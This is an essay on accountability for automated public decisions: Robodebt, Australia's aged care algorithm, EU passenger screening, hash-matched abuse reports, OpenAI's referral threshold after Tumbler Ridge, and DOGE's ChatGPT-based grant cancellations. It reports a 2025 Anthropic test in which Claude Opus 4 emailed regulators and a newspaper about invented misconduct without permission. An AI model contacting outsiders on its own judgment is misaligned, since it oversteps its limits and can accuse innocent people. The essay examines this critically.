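In 2022, Parliament had also required a "digital protections framework" to ensure that the system treated job seekers fairly when they used digital tools. More than three years later, the employment department (DEWR) still hadn't set it up. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, Ombudsman Iain Anderson called for agencies to keep testing automated decisions against law and policy. The department accepted his recommendations and promised not to resume automated cancellations until they complied with the law. It also accepted the recommendations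 in a second report, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argues in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that someone must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it fails. The Australian department had such a person, but it seems to have lacked a rule about when she had to act. An agency could require its head to pause automatic decisions within days of a credible legal warning, at least when the decisions take away someone's income. A short pause costs the agency some money, but a person who loses a month's income may lose their home.

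Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights will have to suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. The authorities can also order the supplier to fix or withdraw the system. But the organisation usually notices the problem first, and it has an incentive to underestimate the threat.

An outside auditor has less reason to play down what it finds, but it examines only some systems. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), for example, has listed the country's aged care assessment system as a potential audit. ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* notes that in December 2024 the government awarded five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion for the assessments. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025. An audit could show whether the system works as intended,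 but the ANAO has no power to suspend the system.

### After the harm: the court that ended SyRI

Courts usually become involved after a system has affected people, but they can rule on the whole scheme as well as the individual case. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from several agencies to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. It held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life, partly because outsiders had too little information to check how the system worked. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

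Campaign organisations brought that case, so it did not depend on one claimant having the money and patience to continue. A system can run for much longer, as Robodebt did, when each person has to challenge the decision in their own case.

### Robodebt: five years of missed chances

Australia calculates unemployment and student benefits using a person's income in each fortnight. Robodebt instead took a person's total earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the period. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the second half. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the benefits she received while unemployed seem too high. Unless she can produce old payslips or bank statements, the government demands money she does not owe.

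In late 2014, while the scheme was still awaiting approval, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. But the proposal that went to the cabinet did not disclose the problem, and the government included the scheme in its May 2015 budget.

A version with more manual work began in July 2015, and the automated version followed in September 2016. The system could start about 20,000 investigations of income discrepancies in a week, as many as staff had once carried out in a year. It also made recipients responsible for explaining the discrepancies, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier.

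In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone did not prove that someone owed a debt. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year. The department did not appeal these decisions. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which normally published its rulings, whereas decisions at Carney's level stayed private. The department dealt with each claimant's debt and carried on with the scheme for everyone else.

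In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a report on Robodebt that criticised confusing letters, poor service and the burden on recipients. The Ombudsman recommended improvements but did not say whether income averaging was lawful. The government then used the report to defend the scheme. The later Royal Commission found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office during the investigation, so the departments were partly responsible for the failure. But the office had also treated a mainly legal problem as a service problem.

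The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision. In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The government recalculated the debt as zero, so the court had nothing left to decide. Another Victoria Legal Aid client, Deanna Amato, continued her case. The government had taken her tax refund to pay a supposed debt of about A$2,750.

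On 19 November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. Eight days later, the court declared Amato's debt invalid, with the government's agreement. By then the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, had advised that the method was unlawful. The court case succeeded where the other controls had failed because Amato had free lawyers and the government could no longer avoid the legal question.

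The government announced refunds in May 2020, and a class action led to a further settlement of A$112 million. The judge who approved it in June 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The judge called the affair a "massive failure of public administration". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

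The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Because it could compel witnesses and documents, it established who had known about the legal advice and how officials had kept the scheme going. By then the scheme had been over for more than three years, so the commission could do little more than help prevent another one.

Two of its recommendations were about automation in general. One was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The other was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

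### An assessment nobody may correct

In November 2025 Australia introduced Support at Home, a programme that pays for care so that older people can keep living at home. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a funding level and another decides how urgently the person needs help. ANAO describes the tool as rules-based, so it doesn't learn from data.

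Australia's aged care algorithm places people in one of eight regular funding levels, which range from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. An error of one level can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to an analysis in Hindustan Times, *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The analysis explains that the designers would ideally have studied what care people in different conditions need and whether it helps them. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support each set of answers called for. The tool also combines eleven tests, each with its own margin of error.

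The assessor cannot replace the result, even if it seems clinically wrong. She can still prepare a support plan and approve some services, but only within the limits set by the algorithms (SocialMag, 2026). In Baum and Laux's terms, her involvement is constitutive but not corrective. Although she is a trained professional who has met the applicant, she can use what she learned only if it fits one of the questions.

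HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had been told they could apply their own clinical judgment to the algorithm's results, but this option disappeared at launch without public consultation. Internal emails in the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show officials agreeing on "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025, a few weeks before the launch. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what it had become.

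The health department later suggested that assessors were to blame if the algorithm produced an inappropriate result, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. This is very close to Elish's moral crumple zone. An assessor can enter a wrong answer, but if she has entered everything correctly and still thinks the result is wrong, she can change it only by altering the answers. That would help the applicant but damage the data the department needs to improve the tool.

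### The case for consistency

Money for aged care is limited, and the department defends fixed results by saying that standardised assessments share it out consistently and equitably. If assessors could raise funding levels whenever they liked, people with similar needs could receive very different amounts depending on who visited them. Sympathetic assessors might also raise levels so often that others would have to wait longer. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026.

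Yet banning overrides removes only some of the inconsistency. Assessors still have to interpret what people tell them, and two assessors may enter different answers for the same man who insists that he manages well. The algorithm then treats those answers consistently, whether or not they are right. A better way to limit inconsistency would be to allow overrides with written reasons, have a second clinician check a sample, and publish how often assessors in each region override the tool. The department would then see whether some assessors were too generous and which results the tool regularly got wrong.

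The outcomes of formal reviews suggest that some results need correcting. Aged Care Guide gives figures for 541 review requests. Reviewers upheld 92 results and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the 224 results they decided on. This is not the algorithm's error rate, since people with doubtful results are more likely to ask for a review. But many people had to go through a review to correct a result that their assessor might have been able to put right on the day.

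Nobody has published the numbers needed to work out whether overrides would reduce errors overall. There is some reason to hope they would, because aged care assessors, like the call workers in Allegheny County, have information about a case that the software lacks. A trial in a few regions could answer the question much better than either side's expectations can.

### The Ombudsman's report of October 2026

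The Commonwealth Ombudsman's inquiry began with complaints about the assessments. In April 2026 the office was not directly investigating the algorithm, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Pressure for a wider examination was growing. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight to return, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* called independent scrutiny critical where automated systems shape people's access to services.

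The resulting report, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The law gave assessors no power to substitute their own decisions, and the public could not find an adequate explanation of how answers turned into funding. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs.

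Anderson faulted the department as well as the software. Orange City Life quotes him as saying that the department had not understood "what legal framework it was meant to create". It had also neglected the quality controls in its contracts with assessment providers and had not checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. It made too little use of complaints to find faults. The missing qualification checks matter for the consistency argument, because results can't be fair if some of the people entering the answers are unqualified.

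EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department defended its preparations by citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had tested the questions but apparently not the final system, which may explain why a Senate hearing was told that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch.

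The report also found that the department had not followed the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation. The criticism about transparency is well founded. The department published information about the funding algorithm only on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the launch, and the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could reproduce the algorithm's results. Blaming the department for the missing monitoring body is less fair, since the Royal Commission addressed that recommendation to the government as a whole.

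The investigation's most important limit is that it did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were right or how often it made mistakes. It therefore shows that the department lacked good grounds for its confidence in the system, but not that most people received too little care. To find that out, a clinician would have to reassess a random sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's results, and then compare the two sets of assessments.

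The Ombudsman's ten recommendations do not bind the government. The most far-reaching is to change the law so that the officials who decide on assessments can replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against an older person's best interests. The Ombudsman also recommended independent clinical evaluation, a full review of the needs-assessment laws and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer information about how to seek a review, and stronger audits.

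### What the government offered instead

In July 2026 the government announced a procedure that lets assessors refer results to the department when they believe the results are wrong. Anderson doubted that this was enough. The decision moves to someone who has not met the applicant, and if the department is slow, an 84-year-old may wait months for help after an assessor has visited him and seen that he needs it.

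On 16 October, ten days before the Ombudsman's report, the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It also promised an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority, with a report to parliament in the first half of 2027. The department "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation for a power to override, without committing to act on it, and pointed to its own procedure for complex cases.

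Both routes may help people with unusual conditions. They would do less for someone whose result is one level too low for ordinary reasons, even though the error could cost him thousands of dollars a year. Limiting reviews to exceptional cases also assumes that the algorithm handles ordinary ones well, which nobody has tested.

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, introduced a bill in 2026 to restore the override. Late that year, a Senate committee also recommended an immediate change in the law, one of 19 recommendations in its interim report on Support at Home. Labor senators declined to comment before the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry until November 2027. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reports that the department was reviewing how the system sets priorities. The committee's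 recommendation shows that assessors still had no legal power to override results a year after the launch. If the Senate passed Ruston's bill, it would still need the support of the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

Parliament and the government can therefore change the system now, but neither needs evidence to leave it as it is. Under Green's proposal, the department would have needed evidence for the algorithm and its ban on overrides before the first assessment, and applicants would not have had to supply that evidence through their complaints.

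### Disability insurance and a general law

Australia may soon face the same choice in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. The scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a person's budget after an assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. A 2026 bill would reportedly go further and let computers make "evaluative determinations", a term that ordinarily means decisions requiring judgment.

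A clear power of that kind would resolve the legal question in Pintarich, because the output would count as a decision even though no person had reached one. It would not show that a program can judge a disabled person's needs. If Australia allows such decisions, the statute should at least let a qualified person replace the result, and parliament should see the evidence from a trial before the power takes effect.

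A general law could settle such points once for every agency. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on a framework for automated decisions in November 2024, in response to the Royal Commission. To deal with the failures in Robodebt and aged care, the framework would need to cover software with fixed rules as well as AI, and require agencies to publish those rules before launch. It should also require agencies to report when a tribunal rejects their method, so that a decision like Carney's reaches someone who can stop the scheme. The monitoring body would be far more useful if it could temporarily suspend a system. An agency that thinks the suspension is wrong should be able to appeal quickly to a court.

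## How should a machine's finding pass to a lawful authority?

Terry Carney's rulings against Robodebt went to a department that could settle each claim and continue the scheme. An automated finding can likewise fail to reach anyone able to act on it. Police or a benefits office can also give a finding too much weight by treating a computer match as proof. A handoff has to guard against both failures.

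### From finding to action

Suppose a fraud unit's software compares tax records with benefit claims and flags Dana, a claimant, for receiving two wages in one month. In a sound handoff, an analyst first checks that both records belong to the same person. The analyst then applies a written threshold, such as an unexplained difference of €300 over three months. One of Dana's wages was paid early, so the difference evens out over the three months and the analyst closes the case.

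If the difference had remained, the analyst would have sent the wage records to the benefits office. A caseworker there would have asked Dana about them, decided the case under the statute, and told the fraud unit what he found.

| Step | What should happen | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software compares records or scans content under set rules | Nobody notices the problem, or staff search wherever they feel suspicious |
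| Human check | A person confirms that the match is real and concerns the right individual | A shared name or a typing error becomes an accusation |
| Threshold for referral | A written rule settles how serious and how certain a finding must be | Staff report everything, or keep back a case that mattered |
| Transfer of evidence | The sender passes on the underlying records and says what nobody has checked | The authority receives a score it cannot question, or evidence that a court may exclude |
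| Independent decision | The competent authority decides for itself under its own law | The sender has in effect made the decision |
| Feedback | The authority tells the sender how the case ended | The sender repeats its mistakes |

Feedback to the sender is easy to neglect because the authority has already finished with the case. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as possible child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him. According to a 2022 New York Times article, he sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account. The sender should therefore have a duty to reconsider its own action when the authority finds nothing wrong.

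### Two human checks on airline passengers

The EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016 sets out several of these steps. Airlines send booking data for flights into and out of the EU to a Passenger Information Unit in each country. The unit's software looks for terrorists and serious criminals by comparing the bookings with databases of wanted people and with criteria that staff set in advance.

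Under Article 6, staff at the unit must review each match individually "by non-automated means" before passing it on. Article 7 forbids the police and any other competent authority from basing a decision that seriously affects someone solely on the automated processing. An officer who receives a traveller's name may investigate, but may not arrest the traveller on the computer match alone.

According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the Directive, in 2019 the software picked out 0.59% of the passengers whose data the units had collected, and the units forwarded 0.11% after manual review. For every million passengers, that means about 5,900 matches and 1,100 referrals, so reviewers dropped roughly four matches in five. One reason is that bookings often lack a date of birth, and many people share a name with someone on a list.

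Without the manual review, police would have received more than five times as many names. But the figures don't show how many of the 1,100 had done anything wrong. The Directive requires countries to count the passengers they flag, but not what the police later found. The figures also don't show how many real suspects the software or the reviewers missed.

In June 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the Directive in case C-817/19, which a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had brought against Belgium's PNR law. The court noted that at least five in six matches in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be wrong on review. It upheld the Directive but interpreted it narrowly.

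The court required each unit to give its reviewers clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match is real, and to keep records of their reviews. Staff may not forward a match if the review gives them no reasonable grounds for suspicion. When the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's result. These requirements help make the human check meaningful, because a supervisor or judge can compare the reviewer's work with the criteria.

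The court also ruled out machine learning that changes its own criteria without human involvement. Such criteria are not set in advance, and a traveller can hardly challenge a result in court if nobody can explain why the software picked her out. Authorities need not show her the criteria while they are still dealing with her case, but she must be able to understand how the system works well enough to decide whether to sue. The ruling leaves room for argument about a model that learns from data once and then stays fixed until people approve a new version. Its criteria would not change by themselves, but its results could be just as hard to explain.

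### Whether anyone opened the file

In the United States, a court's decision to admit a file as evidence can depend on whether a company employee looked at it. Online companies that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026.

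The law does not require companies to search for this material, but many do, usually with hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and identical files have the same hash. If an upload's hash matches one on a list of hashes of known abuse images, the software flags the upload without anyone having to look at it.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, so police normally need a warrant to open someone's private files. It does not restrict private companies. If a company has already searched a file, police may repeat that search without a warrant, but may not go beyond it. Courts must therefore decide whether an officer who opens a file that only software has scanned is repeating the company's search or starting a new one.

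In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had flagged four images attached to a man's emails. Google's staff had previously classified matching images as abuse material, but nobody at the company opened these four before it reported them automatically. A police officer opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain warrants for the man's email account and home.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, held that the officer had gone further than Google because the report gave him only a general category and he learned exactly what was in the pictures by opening the files. The court excluded the evidence and overturned the conviction. A California appeal court had upheld the same search a year earlier, in a state case against the same man.

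Other federal appeal courts have also disagreed about files that matched a hash but that no employee had opened.

| Case | Did police need a warrant? | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| *Reddick*, Fifth Circuit, 2018 | No | Opening the files only confirmed what the match had shown |
| *Miller*, Sixth Circuit, 2020 | No | The match made the contents virtually certain |
| *Wilson*, Ninth Circuit, 2021 | Yes | The court excluded the evidence |
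| *Maher*, Second Circuit, 2024 | Yes | The evidence stayed in because the police had acted in good faith |

Having someone at NCMEC open the file first may not help. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit treated NCMEC as part of the government for this purpose, and held that its analyst carried out a search by opening an email and attachments that the company's software had not matched.

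The rule in *Wilson* seems better because it usually only delays the police. A reliable hash match gives a judge a strong reason to grant a warrant, and officers can then open the file. Having the company's staff view every image instead would be distressing for them and slow at this volume. In either case, the sender should state whether a person opened each file. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that companies often left this unclear, so police had to seek warrants they might not have needed.

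### The account at Tumbler Ridge

A hash list contains images that people have already judged to be illegal. No such list can exist for threats of violence, because the same sentence may come from a novelist, an angry teenager or someone with a gun.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canadian ministers that staff then reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. The staff banned the account but did not contact the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

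On 10 February 2026, the person behind the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account and reported that account to the police.

In this case, detection worked and a person checked the result, but the finding went no further because it did not meet the threshold for referral. The ban then made matters worse in one respect, because OpenAI lost sight of a user it had thought dangerous enough to ban, and no public authority had been alerted. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her second account.

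Geist writes in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI's reporting standard at the time was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In a 2025 blog post that Al-Sibai quoted in the online magazine Futurism, the company said only that it "may" report a case that met a similar test.

The wording has hardly changed since. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but reviewers now need less evidence to refer a case. The user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help reviewers with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. She said only that work on the new criteria dated from "several months ago", and Global News could not get the company to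 say when the criteria had taken effect.

The word "imminent" doesn't easily fit an attack that came eight months after the flag. Canada's Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), when it considered how far a lawyer's duty of confidentiality yields to public safety. The court asked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, serious harm and imminent danger, but accepted that the danger could be urgent even if the harm was some time away. A threshold for chatbots could state that reading explicitly, so that reviewers don't have to stretch the word's ordinary meaning.

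A company should say who makes the final decision on whether to pass a machine's finding to the authorities. OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that experts on OpenAI's legal team make the judgment calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. If a lawyer can overrule the staff who read the conversation, the company should at least record the reason.

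### Ten threats among a million users

The effects of lowering the threshold in response to Tumbler Ridge depend heavily on how rare real threats are. Suppose a chatbot has one million users, ten of whom are planning serious violence. A detector catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers read every flagged conversation, then send on 80% of the real threats and 2% of the false alarms.

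| Stage | Real threats | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Referred to police by reviewers | about 7 | about 20 |

Fewer than 1% of this detector's flags are correct, even though its rates sound excellent. If it reported straight to the police, they would get about 1,009 names, of which nine would belong to dangerous people. If reviewers checked the flags first, the police would get about 27 names, and roughly a quarter would belong to dangerous people. However, the reviewers would set aside about two of the nine dangerous people, in addition to the one the detector missed.

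It is easier to see why in terms of odds. At the start, there is about one real threat for every 100,000 harmless users. The detector is 900 times as likely to flag a real threat as a harmless user (90% divided by 0.1%), and reviewers are 40 times as likely to pass one on (80% divided by 2%). Multiplying gives:

(1 ÷ 100,000) × 900 × 40 = 0.36

That is about 36 real threats for every 100 harmless people referred. Most referrals are still false after two good filters because so few of the people screened are real threats.

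Now suppose the company tells its reviewers to refer cases more readily, and they pass on 95% of real threats and 10% of false alarms. The police receive eight or nine real threats instead of seven, but also 100 harmless people instead of 20. That is about 59 more false referrals for each additional real threat. Some people would accept this to prevent a mass shooting. Others would point out that a visit from armed officers can itself cause harm, and that people who confide violent thoughts to get help may stop doing so.

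The example generously assumes that reviewers are equally good at judging whatever the detector sends them, but a convincing piece of fiction may fool both the detector and the reviewers. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for each real threat may also become worse at recognising real threats, as with the rare weapons in the X-ray experiments.

In March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown warned in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that stricter reporting would mean more wrongly flagged users. He compared this to no-fly lists, from which innocent people have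 struggled to remove their names.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI has promised a first report on the subject in early 2027 and updates every six months.

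At the invented rates above, 100 million users would produce about 2,700 referrals. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it must flag fewer people, pass on fewer flags or face fewer real threats than the example assumes. An outsider can't tell which from the count alone, and to judge the threshold would need to know how many flags the reviewers read, how many referrals the police found credible and how many banned users later committed violence.

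### What British Columbia alleges

On 21 September 2026 the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California. They want the company to pay public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school, and the court to order preventive measures. According to the complaint, OpenAI's reviewers found a credible and specific risk and recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders declined.

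No court has tested these claims. Bereziuk reports in *Canadian province files lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* that the plaintiffs cite a newspaper article for the account of the reviewers' advice. When Sharma (2026) examined the complaint the next day in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, OpenAI had not yet answered the merits of any of the 38 Tumbler Ridge cases before that court. The company argues that they should be heard in British Columbia.

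The central claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision of California's Supreme Court. It held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Extending this duty to OpenAI would be a large step. A therapist knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read text from a stranger. *Tarasoff* also concerned a victim the therapist could identify. But if the complaint is right about the reviewers, trained staff had studied the account and thought it dangerous, so OpenAI had more than a software score to go on.

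*Tarasoff* also shows why a referral shouldn't end the matter. The therapist in that case told the campus police, who briefly detained his patient, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman he had threatened, and about two months later he killed her. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, rightly cautions against assuming that one report would have prevented the attack in Tumbler Ridge. That would have depended on what the police found and what the law let them do about it.

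### Canada's bill and the privacy objections

Canada's digital safety bill, C-34, as introduced by the government in June 2026, would not require chatbot companies to report dangerous users to the police. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 1 December, when the responsible minister said he was open to amendments, according to HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns*.

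Canada's Bill C-34 would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would have to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). This differs from a referral to an authority because the user decides whether to take it up. It may help someone in distress but probably won't stop someone determined to attack.

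Companies would also have to publish safety plans. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* says these must describe any protocol for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often the company uses it. The clause covers criteria for alerting the police only "if any exist", as quoted in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. A company without a protocol could therefore comply without creating one.

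British Columbia's premier has called for a national reporting standard, and its attorney general has asked for changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that the criminal law already applies to technology companies, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

Privacy advocates object even to the present clause. The Epoch Times article argues that it will encourage companies to pass on sensitive conversations, and that police could then read material they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. The government's statement on the bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists the constitutional right against unreasonable search or seizure among the rights the bill engages. A separate bill would require companies to keep more data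 about their customers and make that data easier for police to obtain, sometimes without a warrant, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). If both bills pass, more conversations could lead to a referral, and police could learn more about each person referred.

Geist prefers transparency to compulsory reporting. His approach avoids a flood of defensive reports from companies that fear fines, but publishing a threshold doesn't show whether the company applies it well. Bruno asks what happens to a warning that falls just below the threshold, a question the bill barely addresses. The new regulator could inspect a sample of those cases, with users' names removed, and check whether reviewers followed the published criteria.

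A law can also limit what a referral contains. OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, allows the company to disclose user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Under a similar rule for referrals, the company would send only the passages that caused concern and enough information to find the user, and the police would go to a judge if they wanted the rest of the conversation history.

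Any country that requires companies to monitor conversations should consider US law on child sexual abuse images. It requires companies to report the images they find but not to look for them, partly because a court might treat a company that searches on the government's orders as an agent of the government. The company's searches could then require warrants, and evidence found without one might be inadmissible.

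### Should an AI system ever contact the police itself?

At OpenAI, people decide whether to report a user, but an AI system with access to email could write to the authorities on its own. In May 2025, Anthropic published test results in which its model Claude Opus 4 did this. The testers had told the model to act boldly and given it what looked like evidence of serious wrongdoing. In one test, it found signs that a drug company had falsified safety data from a clinical trial, and it emailed regulators and a news organisation. The testers had invented the company and the data, so a real regulator would have received a confident report of a crime that had not happened.

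Anthropic and OpenAI's published rules now tell their models not to report misconduct to outsiders without permission. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts that such reporting could in principle be right when the misconduct is severe. It tells Claude to rule this out for now because Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for such reports. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid its models to make themselves enforcers of law or morality, and give whistleblowing as an example.

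Anthropic's point about judgment will become less persuasive as models improve. The lack of arrangements for handling a model's report is a more lasting problem. When an employee reports her employer, investigators can question her, learn what she saw herself and hold her responsible if she lied. They can't do this with a model, which may know only the documents that someone chose to show it. A malicious user could plant false evidence to have a rival investigated. Models also run in millions of conversations at once, so a single misjudgment could produce a thousand false reports before anyone noticed.

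Some automated contact with authorities is nevertheless sensible, and some already exists. New car models in the EU must have a device that automatically calls the emergency number after a severe crash, sends the car's location and opens a line to an operator. A false alarm takes some of the operator's time but does not put anyone under suspicion. Google's report in *Wilson* was also automatic, but people had already judged the matching images, and a reliable match leaves little to interpret. Even so, the Ninth Circuit required a judge's approval for the next step.

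A threat in a conversation needs interpretation, and a mistaken report can bring armed police to an innocent person's door, so a person should decide whether to send the report. The hardest cases are those in which someone could die during the delay, such as when a user writes that he is outside a school with a gun. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford to keep trained staff on duty day and night, with a direct line to the police, so that the human decision takes only a minute or two.

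## What happens when a tool goes around the institution that holds the power?

In an institutional bypass, a payment stops or a grant ends without a decision from the body that has the lawful power to make it. This can happen even if the software works as its designers intended. A handoff differs because that body still decides what to do about the machine's finding.

A tool can bypass an institution in three ways. Outsiders may use the tool to do the institution's work. An agency may set policy in code without following the procedure that the law requires for new rules. Or a vendor's system may limit what officials can see and do, so that they can't use powers the law gives them.

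### Bypass, delegation and poor review

Officials often let others decide for them, and much of this is lawful. In Pintarich's case, for example, the tax commissioner had lawfully delegated his power to a deputy. Someone who delegates a power can normally take it back and still has to answer for how others use it. When a tool bypasses the institution that holds the power, nobody has given it that kind of permission.

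Poor review can look like a bypass, because both can leave an official's name on a decision she did not really make. An official who approves 200 recommendations a day to stop benefit payments may barely look at them. But if the payment continues when she rejects one, her office still holds the power, even though it is using it badly. In a bypass, the responsible official's objection makes no difference, because someone else is making the decision.

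The two problems need different remedies. More time and a better screen would help Ines, but not an official whose objections others ignore.

### How DOGE cancelled the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. In early April 2025, recipients of more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million, got letters ending their funding. The letters carried the name of the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald. On 7 May 2026, the federal judge in New York who heard the case concluded that neither McDonald nor anyone else at NEH had made the decision (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

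Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had made it. President Trump had set up DOGE within his executive office in January 2025 to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties and had never worked in government or awarded a grant.

Executive orders had told agency heads to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff responded by rating grants from the Biden years as low, medium, high or not applicable. Before he met the agency's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality". He sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

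Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, give a reason, and stay under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

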